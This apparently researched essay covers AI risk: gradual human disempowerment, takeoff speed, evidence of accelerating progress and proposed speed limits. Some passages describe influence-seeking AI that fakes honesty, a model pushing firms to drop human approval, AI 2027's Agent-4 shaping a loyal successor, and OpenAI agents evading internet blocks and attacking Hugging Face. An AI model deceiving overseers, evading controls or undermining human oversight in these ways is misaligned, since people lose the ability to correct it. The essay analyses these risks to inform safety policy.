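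Outside checks could make such decisions depend less on the companies' goodwill. Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks from its models, and independent experts must review it in certain circumstances. These experts see the report with few or no redactions, and their written findings become public. About once a year, Anthropic will pay an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. These checks are voluntary, and the company said in February that its models did not yet require the expert review.

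Much will depend on what companies let outsiders see and publish. METR recently assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, in what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far. The published version omitted most of the decisive evidence. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that check was dropped partway through.

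## Can irreversible harm come without any decisive stage?

In the dangers described so far, something specific goes wrong: a model is misaligned, a company ignores a warning, or somebody uses AI to seize power. Several researchers think people could also lose control of their future without any such event. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand more work to AI for sensible reasons, until people no longer had the power to take it back.

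A stage of AI development is decisive if the harm would not have happened without that stage's misalignment. Irreversible harm has no decisive stage if many generations of AI have similar faults and fixing any one generation would not prevent the harm. It also has none if every system does what its developers intended and the harm comes from the systems' combined effect on society.

### Easy goals and hard ones

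In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described two ways AI could fail. He thought they were more realistic than AI catching its makers by surprise and quickly overpowering everyone, which he doubted would happen. Both failures assume that researchers never learn to make AI pursue what its users actually want.

One failure arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. But nobody can use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure the result.

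Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen this gap. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might end up hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. Investors might try to use their profits to improve the world, while AI advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded. At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to do this too, and that AI would also be working towards something easy to measure. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", many people would be getting richer, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

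The other failure involves AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because that would get it used. If developers gave more power to models that seemed honest and helpful, they would also reward models that were only good at seeming that way.

These systems would behave well for as long as that was the best way to gain influence. Meanwhile, society would come to rely on so many of them that it could not recover if they failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then cause a few systems to misbehave, which would deepen the crisis and set off other systems. The dependence grows slowly, but this part of the account ends in a sudden breakdown, like the correlated takeovers Carlsmith describes. Unlike an ordinary industrial accident, the breakdown would leave people with powerful systems they could not remove.

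Christiano adds that the end might come without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that nothing happens. By that point the armies would be automated too, so people could not win back control by force. A commenter complained that his calm wording had misled readers, including Vox, into thinking that people would merely become irrelevant.

Christiano expects training to keep producing influence-seeking systems, so fixing one model would not prevent the disaster he describes. However, if most of the systems that failed together were copies of one model, the stage that produced that model could still be decisive.

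### Companies that no longer need people

Another AI safety researcher, Andrew Critch, puts more of the blame on competition. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story with roughly these steps:

1. Technology companies sell software that can manage a firm's staff and make more profitable decisions than its managers do.
2. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management, sometimes including the chief executive.
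3. The most automated firms, in fields such as construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they can operate with no input from anyone else. Critch calls them the "production web".
4. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Even their own boards cannot tell whether they still serve people.
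5. By the time people are certain that they don't, everyone depends on these firms and nobody can shut them down. The firms gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but each version ends the same way. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another the banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

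Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is an example. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one friend to leave the group.

If AI development works like this, no stage is decisive, because another company's model would soon replace any model that people fixed or banned. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure to compete and help companies cooperate, in addition to aligning individual systems. The stories illustrate the idea but can't show how hard real competition is to redirect, since Critch chose their endings. Critch also mentions policy research showing that companies in some industries have competed to raise their safety standards.

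### Three systems that depend on people

The most detailed account of gradual decline, *Gradual Disempowerment*, does not depend on any AI being misaligned. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do partly because of voting, strikes and consumer choice, but more because these systems cannot function without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

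People are both workers and customers in the economy. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, less money goes to workers and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to firms that let AI decide. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so AI takes those jobs sooner.

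This could leave people comfortable but in control of an ever smaller share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. Rising living standards would not reliably indicate safety. In one simplified trajectory they sketch, wages grow at first, then collapse before AI can do every task.

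Ideas and customs have also depended on people to spread. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume most cultural works, a harmful belief could outlast the people it harms. A small early case was "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and later models from other companies easily adopted the same character.

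States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content, and automated police would not refuse an order to break up a protest. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources and depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same comparison and recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to look after people. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so new income does not have to destroy existing institutions.

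Kulveit and colleagues warn that damage to one of these systems can spread to the others, though people might hope to use one system to repair another. For example, a company that replaces its staff with AI can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and then replace more staff.

Fixing a problem in one area can create one in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can afford food again, but they now rely on government payments, and the government no longer relies on their taxes. If it also restricts AI-made propaganda to protect them, it gains power over what they see. As people lose influence in one area, they have fewer ways to resist losing it in others.

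Researchers disagree about where such a decline would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would begin with culture, because people's values shape how they govern the economy and the state. In Chin's model of gradual loss of control, the decline begins with jobs and ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. Where the decline begins affects which early signs governments should look for.

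### Harm that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, which are abrupt large-scale events, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms weaken society until something triggers a collapse. "Decisive" here describes how suddenly the harm arrives, so an accumulative disaster could still have a decisive stage if one model's misalignment caused a harm without which the collapse would not have happened.

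Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI propaganda has destroyed much of the public's trust, and surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

The step from a terrible crisis to a permanent collapse has the least support. Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic showed how fast a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from it.

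The table compares her account and that of Kulveit and colleagues with the single-stage account.

| | Single misaligned stage | Accumulating harms | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A fault in one generation of models | Many smaller harms from different AI systems | AI replaces people in most roles, whether or not it is misaligned |
| Warning signs | Failed tests and incidents, unless the model hides its fault | Frequent crises and weaker recoveries | People's share of income and decisions falls, perhaps while the economy booms |
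| Point of no return | The model can no longer be stopped or its harm undone | A shock hits a society too fragile to recover | People lose every realistic way to regain influence |
| Remedy | Align, test and contain each generation, with central oversight | Separate bodies monitor each sector and share their data | Measure and protect human influence, and limit what AI may decide |

Handing work to AI is not enough to reach the last of these points of no return. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may still keep the right to overrule AI, alternatives to using it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to reverse it.

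### Can people vote, regulate or own their way out?

While AI takes over their work, people will still have votes and property. They could tax AI companies, require human judges and officers, or live on income from shares. Kulveit and colleagues recommend some similar measures, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect most of these only to buy time. Each measure reduces profits somewhat, and the larger the reduction, the harder companies will try to avoid it. Countries that adopt such measures alone may also fall behind.

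Ownership may not preserve power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The aristocrats did not become destitute, though, so their history is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, treats people as onlookers. Their accounts include feedback that speeds up a decline but none that slows it. People have organised against new machines before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have gone on strike over AI, and skilled professionals like them may be better at organising than the weavers were.

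Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's protections for workers may help it absorb job losses, and China's government can control how companies deploy AI. A uniform worldwide decline therefore looks unlikely.

Resistance makes the future harder to predict, but it may fail, as the machine-breakers failed to stop mechanisation. Jedlička thinks people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful group to defend it, and a violent conflict between the two sides might do lasting damage by itself. Differences between countries would help most if countries that kept people in charge could hold out against those that did not.

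### Would aligned AI warn people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might handle difficult problems better and even give people more effective control. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, in one sense of the word, would solve the problem.

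Suppose the automated chief executives in Critch's story were honest and wanted to benefit their shareholders. They could warn their boards that their companies were ceasing to serve anyone, but a board might believe the warning and still be unable to act on it. If board approval slows a company down and its rivals no longer require it, the board may tell its AI to go ahead without approval. Like AI companies that will not pause alone, the boards would need an agreement they could enforce. AI could help them negotiate one, but governments might have to permit the agreement because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

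An AI aligned with a ministry may not serve the citizens under it. Kulveit and colleagues stress that each system can follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts away from what people want.

Something similar could happen among people who use AI at work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI whose output reflects different values from the output of people working alone. If these teams outcompete people working alone because they are faster or more capable, a growing share of important work will reflect values that the people doing it do not hold. Better advice would help people who had not noticed this, but it would do less for those who had noticed and would lose to competitors if they stopped using AI.

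### Is there time to respond?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It suggests that people might deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas a takeover or coup may be unstoppable by the time anyone sees it coming.

The extra time is useful only if people get warnings they will act on. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative AI risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system looked robust until reserves fell so low that a shock could spread through it. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a shock,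 and Vredenburgh wants similar tests for societies that use AI. For example, a government might test whether a hospital could run for a week without AI.

Officials may also underestimate the risk if they judge one decision at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 uses of AI adds an independent 0.01% chance of disaster. The benefits of each use may seem to outweigh its risk, but the combined risk is nearly 10%. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle, a rule against risking very serious harm, does not settle whether officials should judge the uses separately or together.

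Politics could make this worse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments would keep attending to visible emergencies while people's influence slowly declined. Christiano also worries that fixing every small failure may prevent the shock that would provoke a stronger response, a concern also found in *AI Survival Stories*. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

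Some changes also become harder to undo with time. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. Nearly all the work in the world would then depend on systems that did not want the change reversed and could prevent it. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues' account, Christiano's relies on the AI having goals that conflict with people's.

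Nobody has the data to check the essay's tenfold estimate. It would be easier to believe if governments were already measuring how much they depend on AI and how quickly they could manage without it.

### When slow dependence meets a misaligned stage

The gradual and single-stage accounts can both be true. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as a threat that remains even if humanity survives faster threats. In *AI Survival Stories*, any one of four layers of protection is enough to save humanity. Vredenburgh similarly objects that even if technical limits stopped AI from becoming superintelligent, people could still come to depend dangerously on weaker AI.

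Each danger can also make the other worse, as an invented example shows. Let h be the share of society's important decisions that people still control. Suppose it changes each year as follows:

yearly change in h = 0.2 × h × h × (1 − h) − a × h

The last term is the influence people lose, where a is the fraction of their remaining influence that passes to AI each year. The first term is the influence they win back through the kind of resistance that Jedlička finds missing from other accounts. It includes h twice because people need influence to act and need allies who have some, and it includes 1 − h because they can only win back what they have lost.

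Gains and losses balance when 0.2 × h × (1 − h) = a, which happens at two levels of human influence if a is below 5%. Influence settles at the higher level and returns there after a small setback. If influence ever falls below the lower level, people lose more of it each year than they win back, and it shrinks towards zero.

| Yearly loss (a) | Influence settles at | Influence collapses if it falls below | Largest sudden loss people can recover from |
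|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 80% | 20% | Just under 60 points |
| 4.2% | 70% | 30% | Just under 40 points |
| 4.8% | 60% | 40% | Just under 20 points |
| 6% | No stable level | Always collapses | None |

If competition alone pushes the yearly loss to 6%, people's influence collapses even though every model is aligned. No stage is decisive in that case, because there is no misalignment to remove.

Now suppose that a misaligned stage suddenly takes 50 percentage points of influence away from people. In a society with a yearly loss of 3.2%, their influence drops from 80% to 30% and then recovers. With a yearly loss of 4.2%, it drops from 70% to 20% and never recovers. The model and the damage are the same in both societies, but gradual dependence makes the damage irreversible in the second. The misaligned stage is decisive there, since people's influence would otherwise have stayed at 70%, but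 it is not enough by itself to cause irreversible harm.

A misaligned stage can also start a decline without causing a sudden loss. For example, a model that advises companies and ministries might persuade them to stop asking people to approve its decisions. If this raised the yearly loss from 4.8% to 6%, people's influence would fall from 60% to 10% over roughly a century, by less than one percentage point each year. Replacing the model with an aligned one would not stop the decline if the new habits remained.

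The competition behind a gradual decline can also make a misaligned stage more likely because, as Grey and Segerie note, it encourages companies to rush to deploy systems.

The tipping point in the example depends on the assumption that people need allies who still have influence to regain ground. If they could regain it alone, the first term would include h only once, and with a yearly loss below 20% they could recover from any setback that left them some influence. History offers some evidence about which assumption is more accurate. Researchers could study groups that lost their economic importance and compare how much power they still had when they won back their rights with how much they had when they failed to.

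## How much depends on the speed of progress?

If a new generation of AI arrives every two weeks instead of every two years, people have far less time to find out what is wrong with each one before its successor appears. Researchers call the rise of AI from roughly human to far greater ability a *takeoff*, and they have argued for many years about how long it will last. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand their decisions over to AI, is a separate process that could take decades even if AI became superintelligent overnight.

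### Weeks or years?

Yudkowsky set out the case for a fast takeoff in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected one AI project's ability to rise sharply over weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. He argued that an AI that improved its own design would also become better at finding the next improvement, whereas human scientists build better tools but keep using the same brains.

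He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where each atom that splits can set off others. The reaction dies away if each atom sets off slightly fewer than one more on average, and grows exponentially if it sets off slightly more than one. For AI, let k be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, one initial unit eventually leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

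The total is 2 units if k is 0.5 and 10 units if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and improvement continues until something else, such as chips, runs out. Years of modest progress would be weak evidence that no explosion was coming, because k might have been rising towards 1.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed a similar idea as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

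Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the optimisation power, each improvement increases that power, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

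In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff on the grounds that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that people are already using. He counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes more than 20 years, so even this gradual takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval. It would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

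People who expect a fast takeoff cite human evolution as evidence, because a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution was hardly selecting for the ability to invent technology, so it could miss a large improvement for a long time. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, he argued, so they are less likely to miss one.

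So far AI has developed more as Christiano expected, since companies sold useful models for years before AI did much of their research. But world output has not doubled in four years, which is the economic warning in his test. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 or 2028, as companies expect, the most dramatic progress could arrive without that warning.

### Speed, jumps and leads

Yudkowsky's fast takeoff combines rapid progress, a large jump in ability, and a leader far ahead of everyone else, but these need not occur together.

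In the argument about critical tries, fast progress gives people less time to learn from weaker systems, and a jump in capability makes those systems less similar to the dangerous one. Either can happen without the other. If a company produced a slightly better model every day for a month, people would have a close predecessor for each model but no time to study it. If a company spent two years training one model that was far better than anything before it, people would have plenty of time to prepare but nothing similar to practise on.

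A misaligned AI can more easily overpower the world if nobody else has anything comparable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought in which even a small lead becomes unbeatable once AI automates AI research. On this view, the leader's progress compounds, so the gap can only grow.

Faster progress can widen the gap in ability between two companies even if the gap in time stays the same. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, and ability on some scale doubles at regular intervals. The leader is about 19% ahead if ability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. A three-month lead that had been harmless for years could therefore become decisive if progress sped up.

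Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. How reassuring these short leads are depends on how fast AI ability is rising. Rivals can also shorten a lead by copying published ideas or stealing a model's weights, which the simple doubling example leaves out.

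### A race between damage and correction

People correct a fault in time if

time to notice + time to decide + time to repair < time until the harm is permanent

When the danger is that a fault will pass to later models, the time available to fix it depends on how soon the next generation arrives. In a hypothetical example, noticing and repairing a fault takes six months in all.

| A new generation arrives every | Generations that pass in six months |
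|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.5 |
| 4 months | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 6 |
| 2 weeks | 13 |

All of these cases could happen without a sudden jump. Even if each generation were only a little better than the last, people would still be repairing the first when the thirteenth arrived. In the earlier example with ten handovers, the repair rate would fall even though the staff worked as quickly as before.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of how long correction takes. Its agents began trying to get round internet blocks on 8 May, and it shut down the last known version of the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face on 29 July, nearly twelve weeks later. If a new generation arrived every four months, OpenAI would have finished before the next one, but if one arrived every two weeks, almost six generations would have passed by then.

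If everything sped up equally, the result of the race would not change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, explains why an equal speedup is unlikely. People still need time to think and negotiate, and many institutions follow fixed timetables. Speeding up technology tenfold is like keeping it at its normal pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

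If events had moved ten times faster, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and the other negotiators would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course if they'd had only 24 hours to decide. AI advisers might help people decide faster, but people would first have to know that the advisers were trustworthy.

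The speed of AI progress matters less for some direct harms. If an AI releases a pathogen, faster progress makes the attack more likely to come before anyone has built the defences. But after the release, the disease spreads at the same rate whether the AI took a month or ten years to develop.

### Is progress speeding up?

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, contains some of the most detailed public evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code before any further training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

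log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text)

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct piece rises from 37% to 47%. This modest rise accompanied a large gain in ability. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored 0.99, and at about 0.76 a model began solving open problems in mathematics.

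*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects another set of transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

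OpenAI attributes the faster progress mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, so the speedup may not mean that AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. The LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a version of this explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. If that is right, progress should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas it should stay fast or get faster if AI is now driving it.

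The measurements may also be misleading. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI changed the way its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible.

METR's study of Anthropic is more direct evidence of self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. The finding surprised some experts, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30%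 this year.

Anthropic withheld some evidence from the published version, including the analysis of what might slow progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the analysis leaves outsiders unable to check the speed of progress, the most important number in the debate.

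Some accelerations have causes other than AI building AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier one, finding that the best score on Epoch's index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, at roughly that time. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the speed-up at Anthropic is largely in addition to the earlier one.

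MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more general case for expecting rapid progress. When they wrote, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements after pretraining added roughly another factor of three. Together these were equivalent to increasing computing power more than 30-fold a year, while human research effort grew by less than 5% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, they expect total research effort to grow so quickly that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

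The companies' own forecasts are similar. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation by itself. OpenAI thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve fast enough to use them all safely. Companies have a commercial interest in impressive forecasts, but OpenAI is also admitting that its safety work may fall behind.

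### What could slow it down?

More researchers do not produce proportionally more progress if they are all waiting for something else. Anthropic expects AI development to run into Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast and people do the other 10% at their old pace, the work as a whole goes only about nine times as fast. Even a much faster AI could not raise that above ten times.

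At Anthropic, one bottleneck on AI progress is human code review, which is also a safeguard. A shortage of chips or electricity is a safer limit, because it delays the next generation of models without slowing people's inspection of the current one. Anthropic considers it possible but unlikely that such shortages will stall progress.

Experiments may be another limit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% took people about $2,500 worth of work. The best AI agent, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, managed about 1.5%. In a test at Anthropic, Claude made some training code 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. As Anthropic acknowledges,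 the starting code there left much more room for improvement. AI may therefore make easy gains quickly and slow down when only hard ones remain, although the models in the July test are no longer the best available.

AI might also be working on model designs when better data would speed up progress more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. But AI agents already write and filter training data, so AI may not be limited to model designs for long.

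Physical processes are slower still. Anthropic points out that even the most intelligent system would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development. These delays would hold back an AI that needed factories or robots much more than one that only needed to break into computers or corrupt its successor. They would also hold back people trying to rebuild a power grid or develop a vaccine.

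### How does AI 2027 compare with events?

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a takeoff month by month. The AI agents of a fictional company, OpenBrain, surpass the best human programmers by March 2027 and the best AI researchers by that autumn. Superintelligence follows around the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented this as roughly the most likely course of events, but their median forecasts for AGI were somewhat later.

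In the story, a model called Agent-4 is a decisive misaligned stage. OpenBrain's staff find evidence that it is misaligned and aims to make its successor loyal to itself. In one ending, a committee lets the work continue because a Chinese competitor is close behind, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and the company builds safer models. People notice the misalignment in both endings, and in the first, speed causes harm mainly by making them afraid to stop.

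Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic puts the real world several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The comparison is loose, because the scenario's multipliers apply to progress in algorithms, while METR measured overall ability.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Forecasters often measure progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, meaning how long a person would need to do them. Naam looked at data from real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that AI was completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts implied. Between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicts. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy.

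Both findings could be correct if models are improving quickly on tests and more slowly at real work. Takeoff would then depend on whether AI research is more like the tests or the real work. Writing fast code for a fixed goal is like a benchmark, while choosing what to investigate is more like Naam's messy work. Events so far cannot confirm or refute the scenario's most important claims, which are about 2027 and later. A takeoff that began in 2029 would pose the same danger, although people would have two more years to prepare.

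### When is it worth waiting?

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why permanent consequences make waiting more valuable. Suppose a developer can flood a canyon for a reservoir now or decide later, when people will know more about what the canyon is worth. Only waiting keeps both choices open, because flooding is permanent. A comparison of today's expected costs and benefits misses the value of being able to act on what people learn later. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even for people who aren't risk-averse.

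An invented example applies this to AI. A model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it brings 100 units of benefit. If it is unsafe, it does 500 units of permanent harm. Waiting a year reduces the benefit from 100 units to 90.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn for certain whether it is safe, and release it only if it is | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
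| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 | 31 |
| Release now, if people could undo the harm at a cost of 20 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 | 88 |

Releasing the model now looks worthwhile compared with never releasing it, but waiting is worth twice as much. Waiting has no advantage if people could easily undo the harm, or if they learn nothing while they wait.

Amodei's change of mind about slowing down follows the same logic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

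Waiting can also do permanent harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI brings cures sooner, a delay will let people die who could have been saved. Amodei also fears that authoritarian states would take the lead if democracies stopped, which might be hard to reverse. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the loss from it exceeds about 56 units instead of 10. Irreversibility therefore does not automatically favour delay, and people have to compare the permanent losses on each side. The case for delay is strongest when the possible harm is extinction, because most other losses leave survivors who can do better next time.

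### Speed limits

Amodei proposed a three-step plan in September 2026. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law restricts such agreements. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman did the same for OpenAI. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that this step does not slow anyone's training. It is meant to let outsiders check whether companies keep later promises.

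In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called for legislation. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes his most specific proposal, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would be exempt and that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

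Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. In the invented example where detection and repair take six months, a 14-day wait alone would still leave room for 13 generations, compared with three for a 60-day wait and two for a 90-day wait. The real numbers would be lower because training also takes time, but as training speeds up, the wait provides more of the protection. The wait also gives people time to inspect a model when inspection is most useful, after the model is complete and before it influences the next one.

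The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says it used the time to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay. Six weeks is still a serious sacrifice for a company whose lead over its rivals may be only a few months.

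### Limits on ability

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits would rise as safety measures improved and as people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The main requirement for passing the first would be that people can still monitor what the models do.

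Limiting AI's abilities until developers can show progress avoids a weakness of waiting periods, which end on schedule whether or not anyone has solved the problem. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen if a company exceeded it.

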